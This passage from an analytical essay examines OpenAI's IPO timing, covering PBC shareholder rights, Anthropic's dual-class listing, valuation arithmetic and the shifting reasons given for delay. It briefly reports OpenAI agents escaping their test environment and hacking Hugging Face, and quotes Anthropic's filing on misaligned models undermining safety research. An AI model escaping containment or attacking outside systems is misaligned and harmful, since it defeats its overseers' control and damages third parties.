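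This protection is incomplete. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but its right to remove them is "non-exclusive", as Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier review, so other shareholders may have some power to dismiss a director they couldn't replace. How much of that power public investors would get depends on share terms that OpenAI hasn't yet published. OpenAI would have to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of any significant change in governance.

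The other gap concerns lawsuits. Delaware lets shareholders sue the directors of a PBC for failing to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion, which very few investors have. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A listing would therefore let thousands of investors bring a case that only OpenAI's largest owners can bring now. They would probably lose, because directors need only have made an informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. But even a weak case can take years and expose internal messages.

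### How Anthropic sold shares without selling control

Anthropic showed in November 2026 that a lab can go public while giving public investors almost no say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the arrangement "novel". The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote. A single Class F share, owned by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board.

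According to the filing, Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares, and the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Employees hold Class E shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

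Investors accepted all this, as they often do with technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on keeping control, so the difference doesn't prove that limiting shareholders' power is good for business.

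OpenAI could probably list on similar terms, with its Foundation filling the role that Anthropic splits between its founders and its trust. OpenAI's leaders would then have little to fear from a shareholder vote, whatever they decided during rapid self-improvement. But they would still face a daily share price, reporting duties and lawsuits. These, and the legal risks of the IPO itself, are more convincing reasons to stay private than shareholder votes.

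### What happens to research after a listing

There is some evidence that going public harms research even without a takeoff. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein studied American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003. He compared those that completed their IPO with those that withdrew. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones could have been misleading, because companies choose when to list, perhaps just after their best work.

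Companies also withdraw for their own reasons, so Bernstein used stock-market swings as a source of random variation. A company is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after it files. Such a short swing should have little other effect on the quality of the company's inventions years later, so any difference in quality linked to the swing can be attributed to the IPO.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of their inventions, measured by how often later patents cited theirs, fell by about 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Some of their best inventors left, and those who remained did less valuable work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying patents and other firms.

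The study supports Altman's general unease, but it may not apply well to OpenAI. The companies in it were far smaller, and AI laboratories leave much of their best work unpatented. OpenAI's staff had already sold billions of dollars of shares without an IPO, so many of the people who would be tempted to leave once they became rich have already had the chance. If AI took over much of the research, losing a scientist would also matter less than it did in Bernstein's companies. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors, which suggests that a structure like Anthropic's might limit the decline.

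### The case for being public during a takeoff

Altman's reasons for staying private concern OpenAI's interests. People outside the company might need information about it most during a takeoff. In April 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the benefit of being public: "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's S-1 filing shows what outsiders can learn when a lab prepares to go public. In it, Anthropic warns that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Ortutay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage saying that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work or pass flaws on to its successors. Anthropic also told investors that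 it might become worse at measuring its models' alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. AI companies had discussed such dangers for years, but Anthropic could be held liable in court for what it wrote in the filing.

Mowshowitz was less impressed with Anthropic's prospectus, which he thought mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and played down the danger to make the company sound normal. Lawyers who write risk factors to prevent lawsuits have little reason to say how likely each risk is. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, argued in the SEC's consultation that investors learn most when a company explains its own exposure to a risk and how it plans to deal with it. A laboratory could comply with every rule and readers might still not know how close it was to a takeoff.

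The financial disclosures are more useful. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Outsiders know OpenAI's equivalent figures mostly from leaks. Audited accounts would better help a supplier decide whether to build OpenAI a data centre, or a government assess what would happen if the company failed.

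The other argument for a listing is fairness. If AI that builds AI creates enormous wealth while OpenAI is private, that wealth would go to its Foundation, its staff, Microsoft and a small group of rich investors. A listing would let people with ordinary savings and pensions own some of the company, an idea Altman had said he liked. They could also lose money, and anyone who bought at a valuation of around $1 trillion would have missed most of the growth that early investors enjoyed.

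## What waiting does to the price of the shares

Altman may also have had the share price in mind. If a takeoff would make OpenAI far more valuable, the company would seem to raise more money per share by selling afterwards. The quoted parts of his message don't make this argument, but readers could easily make it themselves. The argument is incomplete, because investors who see that a takeoff is possible will pay more for the shares before it happens.

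### When investors and the company agree

Take a company that would be worth $2,500 billion with a takeoff and $700 billion without one. These figures are invented, as are the probabilities that follow. If everyone puts the chance of a takeoff at 10%, and we ignore interest and the extra return investors want for taking risks, the company is worth

0.1 × $2,500 billion + 0.9 × $700 billion = $880 billion

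Suppose the company wants to raise $60 billion. If it sells shares now, the buyers add $60 billion to a company worth $880 billion and get 60/940 of it, or 6.4%. If it waits until everyone knows the outcome, it sells a 2.3% stake after a takeoff, or 7.9% if there was none. The existing owners' stake is then worth $2,500 billion or $700 billion, which averages $880 billion at these odds. Selling now also leaves them with $880 billion on average, but with a little less after a takeoff and a little more without one.

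Waiting therefore gains them nothing on average, and the company goes without the money in the meantime. *Rational IPO Waves* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2005) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model that assumes founders and investors have identical information. Each founder owns a patent that will expire, so delay uses up profitable years. If market conditions never changed, the founder should list at once.

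In their model, waiting has value only because market conditions change. A founder who lists and spends the proceeds can't undo the investment if conditions then worsen. Keeping the option to list later protects against that, much as OpenAI's filing gave it "optionality". Conditions are good when investors accept low returns, when companies in general expect high profits, or when the profitability of new companies is very uncertain.

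Uncertainty makes conditions better because growth compounds. A company that grows by 10% a year for 15 years ends up 4.2 times as large. A company with an even chance of growing by 20% a year or not at all ends up either 15.4 times as large or the same size, which averages 8.2 times. Investors will pay more for the second company, although its average growth rate is the same.

So in this model, uncertainty about a takeoff would be a reason to list *sooner*. Pástor and Veronesi say such uncertainty is probably high during technological revolutions. They tested the model on American IPOs from 1960 to 2002 and found that more companies listed after share prices had risen and after two proxies for uncertainty had increased.

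Unlike OpenAI, the companies in the model produce nothing until they list. Pástor and Veronesi also deliberately leave out a founder's wish to keep control and the possibility that insiders know more than investors. Altman's case for waiting could depend on either.

### When the company knows more

The standard work on unequal information is *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984), by the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf. It assumes that managers know more than investors about what their company is worth, and that they act for its existing shareholders. If they sell new shares for less than the shares are worth, the buyers gain at the existing shareholders' expense. The managers may therefore turn down a good investment if they can only pay for it by selling shares.

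Suppose insiders at the invented company, meaning the leaders who decide when to list, put the chance of a takeoff at 30% while investors still put it at 10%. Insiders then value the company at $1,240 billion and investors at $880 billion. Investors again pay $60 billion for 6.4%. But insiders value the company at $1,300 billion with the new cash, so they think the buyers have a stake worth about $83 billion. By their reckoning the existing owners have lost about $23 billion. In general,

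loss = *R* × (*I* − *M*) / (*M* + *R*)

where *R* is the money raised, *I* is the insiders' valuation and *M* is the investors' valuation, both before the sale. Raising $20 billion instead of $60 billion would cut the loss to $8 billion.

The company could avoid the loss by waiting, though not necessarily until the takeoff. Once investors also put the chance of a takeoff at 30%, they will accept 4.6% of the company for their $60 billion.

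If investors are more hopeful than insiders, the company should list early. With insiders at 10% and investors at 30%, investors pay $60 billion for 4.6% of a company that insiders value at $940 billion including the new cash. Insiders think that stake is worth only $43 billion, so the existing owners gain about $17 billion. They would lose that gain if investors became less hopeful before the listing.

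| Chance of a takeoff | Insiders' valuation before the sale | Investors' valuation before the sale | Share sold for $60 billion | Existing owners, as insiders see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 10% | $880 billion | $880 billion | 6.4% | No gain or loss |
| Insiders 30%, investors 10% | $1,240 billion | $880 billion | 6.4% | Lose about $23 billion |
| Insiders 10%, investors 30% | $880 billion | $1,240 billion | 4.6% | Gain about $17 billion |

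Securities law limits how far a company can profit from investors' optimism. If insiders were pessimistic because of a material fact they had left out of the prospectus, such as a failed training run, the buyers could sue. Insiders who had disclosed the facts but drew a gloomier conclusion from them than investors did would be at much less legal risk.

Insiders can also be wrong. They see the experiments, but owning shares and having spent years on the technology may make them too hopeful. If 10% was the right figure, the optimistic insiders who waited would have avoided no loss and gone without $60 billion of computing.

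Even if they are right, the $23 billion loss is less than 2% of the company's $1,240 billion value, and a company that fell behind a rival for lack of chips could easily lose more than that. A private funding round at the same price would cost just as much, unless investors who saw the evidence in confidence raised their valuation.

### What a decision to list would tell investors

If investors believe that good technical news would make OpenAI delay its IPO, they may see a decision to list as a sign that the technical news is bad.

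Suppose investors see a one-in-four chance that the invented company's leaders have strong evidence of a coming takeoff. The chance of a takeoff is 30% if they have that evidence and about 3.3% if they don't. The weighted average is 10%, so investors value the company at $880 billion. The company then announces an IPO. Investors are sure it would have waited if its leaders had the evidence, so they lower their estimate of the chance of a takeoff to 3.3%. Their valuation falls 14%, to $760 billion, although nothing has changed in the company's laboratory.

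This makes listing even less attractive to a company that does have good news. It would have to sell at a valuation of $760 billion, which would cost its existing owners $35 billion instead of $23 billion. So it waits, and the companies that list are the ones without good news, as investors assumed.

Myers and Majluf predicted that share prices would fall when listed companies announced sales of new shares. Paul Asquith and David Mullins found in *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution* (1986) that industrial companies' shares fell by about 3% on average on such announcements. OpenAI is private and has no daily share price, so any such effect would appear in what investors offered for its shares.

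### Other reasons to list

The signal is weaker if the company has other reasons to list. Suppose the invented company is so short of cash that, even with good news, there is an even chance it lists. After the announcement, investors would put the chance of a takeoff at about 7% and value the company at $829 billion, a fall of 6% instead of 14%. If they thought it would list regardless of its news, they would learn nothing about its technology from the decision, though they might worry about its finances.

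The need for cash can also outweigh the loss from a low price. At a valuation of $880 billion, the optimistic insiders should still list if they expect the $60 billion to add at least $84.5 billion to the company's value. That is a high return, but a laboratory that couldn't otherwise pay for its computing might well expect it.

OpenAI's cash burn makes a need for money a plausible explanation for a listing, but the company isn't desperate. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, but doesn't say how much of this was cash. The more cash OpenAI has, the harder it would be for investors to attribute a listing to need. And if a takeoff required a great deal of computing, a sudden hurry to list could be a sign of good technical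 news.

Amazon had also given OpenAI a direct incentive to go public. Of the $50 billion Amazon promised in March, $35 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). While that condition stood, OpenAI would have had less need of an IPO to get the money if it was close to the milestone, so listing for that purpose would have suggested that the milestone was far off. Amazon reportedly paid in full without a listing, so OpenAI had either reached the milestone or persuaded Amazon to drop or change the condition.

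OpenAI could also be waiting to see how other listings go. Aghamolla and Guttman (2021), in *Strategic Timing of IPOs and Disclosure*, model companies that each know their own quality but not how eager investors are. Some wait to see how the market receives the first companies to list, which tend to be the better ones. In that model, an early listing is a good sign about the company, the opposite of what investors might infer from Altman's message.

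When OpenAI filed, it joined SpaceX and Anthropic in a queue of listings worth about $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Waiting would let OpenAI watch the other listings, but investors may have less money left for a company that lists later. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

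Investors can infer little about OpenAI's technology from a decision to list, because there are so many possible motives. Altman also wrote only that delay "could be" advantageous. Anthropic, for example, listed a few weeks after the period in which METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so its listing did not mean that technical progress had stalled.

### What $687.69 a share implies

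The tender offer provides a baseline for estimating what a later IPO would be worth to OpenAI's shareholders. Babu gives the "current share price" as $687.69, which implies about 1.24 billion shares at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. With that many shares, the $1 trillion that Reuters had reported as the upper end of OpenAI's target would mean about $807 per share, 17% more than the tender price.

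This calculation only works if the price and the valuation are based on the same shares, and they seem to be. Calcalist reports that the valuation in the tender offer matched the post-money valuation from March. Verdict puts OpenAI's value before that round at $730 billion, and the $122 billion it raised brings that to $852 billion. So the 1.24 billion shares include those sold in March.

If in June Amazon had not yet received the shares for its conditional $35 billion, OpenAI had only about 1.19 billion shares. But Amazon would have them by the time of a listing, so 1.24 billion is still the better number for calculating an IPO price. OpenAI has since bought back about 10 million shares and has presumably issued new ones to staff, which would change the result slightly.

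The money raised in the IPO is a bigger source of error. If OpenAI raised $60 billion and was worth $1 trillion *including* that money, the existing shares would be worth $940 billion, or about $759 each. Shareholders would have gained 10% on the tender price instead of 17%.

OpenAI's valuation has risen much faster than its share price. Fortune reported that the 2024 sale to SoftBank was priced at $210 a share and valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which implies about 750 million shares. From then until June 2026, the valuation rose 5.4-fold and the share price 3.3-fold, because OpenAI had many more shares. The comparison is rough because the 2025 reorganisation changed what OpenAI's owners held, but the price per share is still the relevant figure for an employee deciding whether to wait for an IPO.

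The tender price is probably weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected from a takeoff. 金融界 reports that preparations for the offer began after the March round, and OpenAI used that round's valuation of $852 billion. If its leaders privately valued the company at $1,240 billion, as in the invented example, buying $7 billion of shares at the lower valuation transferred about $3 billion in value from the staff who sold to the remaining owners. There is no public evidence that the leaders privately valued the company that highly.

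In September, OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion from private investors, or about $1,130 a share, and they refused. OpenAI clearly valued itself more highly than they did, and waiting to sell shares can be profitable in that situation. But sellers usually ask for more than they expect to get, and according to Landymore, investors complained about opaque accounts and how fast OpenAI was spending. Evidence of a coming takeoff might not settle those doubts about the business.

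### What happened to Anthropic's shares

Investors valued Anthropic, a similar company, at $965 billion in its May funding round. In November it priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That valuation counts all the shares it might have to issue, including those promised to staff.

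Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the total, before fees, for roughly 8% of the company.

Anthropic's existing shares gained about 43% while their owners waited from May to November, if the $1.5 trillion valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do. Yet the price was lower than many had expected. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that Anthropic's revenue growth had begun to slow, and that some investors who met the company thought it would have to aim for a lower price.

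On 19 November, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, as the Nasdaq index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). At the closing price, buyers in the IPO had made $16 billion. Some of that gain was to be expected, because banks usually price IPOs a little low to make sure the shares sell.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
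|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | 9% lower |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% lower |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
| 4 December | About $120 | 45% higher |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares closed below the offer price on their fourth day of trading. Six days later, they rose by about 16% in one session (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 24 November, Anthropic seemed to have sold at a good price, but by 4 December that price seemed far too low, because the IPO shares were worth about $42 billion more than the buyers had paid.

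Neither date shows whether Anthropic should have waited, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for its shares in spring 2027, or how likely its leaders thought a takeoff was when they sold. Investors were also reacting to slower revenue growth, a fall in AI shares generally and proposals to slow AI development, so the price can't be read as a forecast of self-improvement. Pástor and Veronesi had 43 years of IPO data to separate such causes, but none of those companies was delaying its IPO until AI could build its own successor.

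Anthropic's value also swung widely, rising by roughly $800 billion between its low on 24 November and 4 December. That is more than twice the $360 billion disagreement between insiders and investors in the invented example. OpenAI's leaders could be right about a takeoff and still lose more by listing in a bad week than they gained by waiting.

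## What happened to the listing date after June 2026, and why

Seventeen days after Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. OpenAI's leaders also gave 2027 as the year in August and December, but the reasons for the delay kept changing. In his message, Altman had given self-improving AI as a reason to delay. By the end of the year, reporters and executives had also cited a $1 trillion valuation, the fall in SpaceX's shares, OpenAI's growth and public alarm about AI safety.

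| Date | Who gave it | Expected listing | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reuters, on finance chief Sarah Friar's aim | 2027 | None reported |
| December 2025 | Altman, on a podcast | Did not know whether it would be 2026 | None |
| Spring 2026 | Friar, by a second-hand account | 2026 would be aggressive | Probably readiness |
| Before the June filing | Reuters | September 2026 at the earliest | None reported |
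| 8 June 2026 | Altman, to staff | Within the next year | A fast takeoff could delay it, and the cost of computing could bring it forward |
| 25 and 26 June 2026 | New York Times and Bloomberg | Leaning towards 2027 | SpaceX's share price, and Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation |
| 19 August 2026 | Friar, to staff | 2027, or sooner | Strong growth could bring it forward |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman, to the journalist Alex Heath | No date reported | Safety, as a reason to slow research |
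| 11 September 2026 | Altman, to Fortune | Not 2026 | Safety and the public mood |
| 3 December 2026 | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, in a memo | 2027, as Bloomberg reported it | None, but staff should expect more scrutiny |
| 8 December 2026 | Brockman, on stage | 2027 "most likely" | OpenAI will list when it thinks the time is right |

The expected listing year hardly changed, except for a few months in 2026 when an autumn listing seemed possible. The question is why OpenAI hurried in the spring, stopped hurrying in June and ruled out 2026 in September.

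### How 2026 came into view

Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was targeting a 2027 IPO, but Altman said soon afterwards that there was no specific plan, according to Fortune. By December the press was reporting a possible IPO in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Communicate's *‘Zero percent excited’*, which cites the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. But after interviewing Altman that month, Kantrowitz concluded in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that an IPO "isn't coming anytime soon".

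In the spring, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reportedly considered a 2026 listing aggressive and disagreed with Altman about it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from X AI Builder Pulse's *OpenAI Scale-Up*, a digest of other people's reporting. If the report is right, Altman wanted to list sooner than Friar did, only a couple of months before he told staff about the advantages of waiting.

OpenAI then submitted its draft S-1 about half a year earlier than the October plan had suggested. Anthropic had announced its own submission a week before. Rivalry may have affected the timing, but that announcement can't have started OpenAI's process, because a draft takes months to prepare. Filing in June made a 2026 listing possible, but events over the next three months moved the listing back to the year Friar had originally aimed for.

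### The lean towards 2027

The New York Times published its report on 25 June. Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of OpenAI, reproduces the newspaper's announcement, which cites "people involved in the company's deliberations". According to Ma, a top consideration was how shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had performed since its IPO. SpaceX had raised $85 billion, and its shares rose at first, valuing it at $1.8 trillion, then quickly tumbled. Investors who had just lost money on one large technology listing might well offer less for the next. Markets were volatile for other reasons too, including the war with Iran.

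Bloomberg reported a day later that OpenAI might not list until 2027, which would put its listing after Anthropic's. Dina (2026) adds in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier debut at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation. Marcus relayed a less flattering rumour that Altman's own advisers had told him he couldn't get that price.

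CNBC found that OpenAI had not set a listing date or held pre-IPO meetings with investors. A company planning to list in September would probably have begun those meetings by then, so OpenAI's preparations, as well as what people told reporters, pointed to a delay.

SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, saw its shares fall by as much as 13% on the news. Its shareholders had evidently been counting on an early listing, even though the press had reported Altman's "within the next year" two weeks earlier. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, the banks working on the IPO, also slipped.

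As Ma and Dina describe them, these reports covered prices and markets but not self-improving AI. Altman may have given his staff one reason while his colleagues gave reporters others. A company can want a higher price and also worry about being public during a takeoff, so these reasons are compatible. But people close to the decision evidently thought the financial reasons mattered more, or were at least easier to explain to a journalist.

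### Friar's condition

Friar told an all-hands meeting on 19 August that OpenAI would be public in 2027. She said it could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect" (if growth keeps picking up), according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She said that annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, and 50% among business customers. OpenAI's AI product for coding and other work had reached 20 million weekly users.

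*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Friar played down the IPO, calling it "another fundraise". She also said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. Altman had told staff in June that the need for money for computing could hasten the listing. Ten weeks later, Friar in effect said that it hadn't done so yet.

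Friar's condition concerned OpenAI's accounts and Altman's argument about self-improvement concerned the technology, but the two could also conflict. If AI improved faster, OpenAI would have better products to sell, and its revenue would probably grow faster. That would bring the listing forward by Friar's reasoning, but by Altman's it could be a reason to delay.

OpenAI was in a weaker position than Friar's figures suggested. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had passed OpenAI's for the first time, and Anthropic had made a small operating profit while OpenAI's losses grew sharply. CNBC reported that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances and that some were nervous about a run of executive departures. SpaceX shares were still trading unevenly. Friar told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race".

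### The summer pause and "not 2026"

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced research in response. It also delayed a major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. ThePrint reports that OpenAI froze some experiments and tightened its safeguards after its researchers also found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable of more advanced cyberattacks.

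Altman explained the slowdown to Alex Heath, who runs the technology publication Sources. The interview came out on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Talking about research, Altman says in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." Heath's introduction lists Astra, competition with Anthropic, the path to AGI and "why people hate AI" among the topics, and does not mention the IPO.

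Two days later, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quoted him as expecting OpenAI "to be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". OpenAI still announced Astra that same day, one day before Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared. The pause covered part of OpenAI's research, and its business carried on much as before.

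Public alarm rose sharply the following week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Bloomberg, Altman told OpenAI staff the same week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work.

In an interview on 11 September with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". When pressed on whether he meant 2027, he answered "I would say not 2026", and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on how companies and governments could work together. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation that there would be no listing in 2026. She adds that the listing might come in 2027 "or later",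 since OpenAI had published no target.

This was a different reason from the one Altman gave in June. He was now talking about whether companies could control the systems they already had, and about "what the moment is like in society with this technology". The public can be calm or alarmed whether AI is improving slowly or beginning a takeoff.

If OpenAI had not ruled out 2026, it could have decided as late as November and still listed before Christmas, provided the SEC had finished reviewing the company's draft. Altman said OpenAI was happy to delay.

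### Brockman in December

*OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a memo Brockman sent staff on 3 December. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, so people would look harder at OpenAI's business figures. The main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning money counts for more the sooner it arrives. He told staff to consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it, and to stop pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. They were to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

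On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled well below its internal outlook, and AI shares fell. Five days later, Shontell asked Brockman about the timing of the listing at a Fortune conference. Brockman said OpenAI would list when it decided the time was right, and that 2027 was "kind of the area that we think is most likely", Lichtenberg reports. His view matters a good deal because he oversaw more than half the company by then, according to a Financial Times profile.

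"Most likely" allowed for a date other than 2027. In August Friar had said 2027 or sooner, but by December the only realistic alternative was later. If OpenAI had filed publicly on 8 December, the 15-day rule would have prevented its roadshow from starting before 23 December, so a 2026 listing was no longer practical. Brockman may not have meant to signal anything by the wording, since he presented it as something the company had already said.

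### The case that money explains the date

The Decoder was sceptical of Altman's argument as soon as it leaked. Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI was still burning cash, so a listing in June risked "losing valuation ground". On this reading, Altman needed to wait anyway, and self-improving AI gave him a better-sounding reason. If so, we would expect OpenAI's results to have kept comparing badly with Anthropic's, and OpenAI's leaders to have used the extra time to improve them.

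Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on revenue in the second quarter, and it listed in November. OpenAI's cash burn for the year also came in far above plan. Brockman's memo reads like an instruction to get the figures into shape for investors. The Decoder published its explanation before any of this happened, which makes it more persuasive than one put together in December.

Growth alone explains the delay less well. When Friar spoke in August, annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, a little over a third more than at the start of the quarter, which implies it started at about $30 billion. By the end of September it was about $50 billion, a rise of roughly two-thirds in three months. Three days before Altman's Fortune interview, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualised revenue had risen 20% from June to July alone. Her condition for a 2026 listing looked as if it was being met,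 but Altman still ruled one out.

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in October, so an autumn listing would have meant selling shares just as growth ended. Altman may have known that the growth would not last, but nobody has reported that OpenAI's leaders foresaw this in September. The company missed its internal outlook in the fourth quarter, which suggests they expected growth to continue.

A weak stock market is a better explanation for OpenAI's June decision than for its later ones. If share prices had determined the date, OpenAI should have become keener to list when they recovered and warier when they fell. The Nasdaq reached a record in October, but OpenAI did not reconsider listing in 2026. In the sell-off that followed, the index fell 5.5% on 5 November alone, to about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web. Anthropic still sold its shares two weeks later, at a price above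 its planned range. In December, after another fall in AI shares, OpenAI's target was 2027, as it had been before the sell-off.

This doesn't rule out the market explanation. OpenAI was not about to list in November, so it had no decision to change, and a date in 2027 left months for prices to recover. Investors were also treating the two companies differently, since OpenAI was having trouble filling a $20 billion private round. The full headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, includes the claim that markets aren't the culprit, but this was Altman's account of his own motives.

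Some private investors accepted a $1.25 trillion valuation in the autumn, but OpenAI did not speed up its plans to list. This suggests that Altman was not simply holding out for $1 trillion, since he should then have become keener to list once investors accepted that price. However, those investors put in much less than an IPO might have to raise, and their willingness to buy doesn't prove that the whole market would pay $1 trillion.

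The sum at stake was also smaller than the headline number suggests. Say OpenAI had raised $60 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion when Altman thought it was worth $1 trillion. By the formula for selling shares too cheaply, existing owners would have lost

$60 billion × ($1,000 billion − $852 billion) / ($852 billion + $60 billion) ≈ $9.7 billion

That is about 1% of the company, and less than three months of its 2026 cash burn. Waiting for it made sense only if the delay did little harm, which was true in June, when OpenAI still had most of the March money. Altman may also have cared about the symbolism of a trillion-dollar debut, or about OpenAI being worth less than Anthropic.

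OpenAI may have delayed the listing because it wasn't ready. That explanation fits the whole record quite well, but it would fit almost any delay, since a company can always find something it hasn't finished and OpenAI did not say what remained to be done. Friar aimed for 2027 in October 2025 and reportedly thought 2026 too ambitious the following spring, and OpenAI did not list in 2026. It had not met investors by late June, had lost several executives by August, and was still telling staff in December to get used to the pressures of a listing.

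### Whether safety fears moved the date

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the date had been 2027 for months, through at least three different accounts of why. She lists valuation, readiness and safety, and adds that this "does not make the safety explanation untrue". The order of events supports her caution. OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 in June, before the Hugging Face hack and well before Coxon resigned, so neither can have caused that lean. (Stan writes that the 2027 date first surfaced in June. In fact Reuters had reported it the previous October, which only strengthens her point.)

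Safety could still explain why Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, after Friar had left it open. But Friar spoke weeks after the hack, and she made a 2026 listing depend on growth. If OpenAI's leaders thought the hack itself ruled out a listing that year, it's odd that she told the whole staff it was still possible. The main changes between 19 August and 11 September were the public reaction and the arrival of a more capable model.

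Public alarm is a good reason to postpone an IPO, and partly a commercial one. Executives would have spent the roadshow answering questions about rogue agents. The alarm might also have led to new laws, and investors would have wanted a lower price to cover the risk. This makes it hard to separate concerns about safety from concerns about valuation. Garfinkle accepts that the fears were valid but wonders whether it is "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present", with more than $180 billion of investors' money in OpenAI and no sale expected soon.

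Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September that AI companies "must slow the pace" of improvement, and promised independent evaluators permanent access inside the company. Anthropic filed publicly 44 days later, so a laboratory could voice the concern publicly and still list that autumn. OpenAI had more to answer for because its own agents had done the hacking, and it might reasonably have judged the timing differently. It also had weaker results to show investors.

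If safety was the main reason for the delay, OpenAI should have been able by December to cite progress on safety as a reason a listing was closer. Brockman's reported remarks on preparing for public investors were about revenue, customers and advertising. His silence on safety isn't strong evidence, because he had been asked about the business, but he did not repeat Altman's condition when asked about timing.

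### Whether self-improvement moved the date

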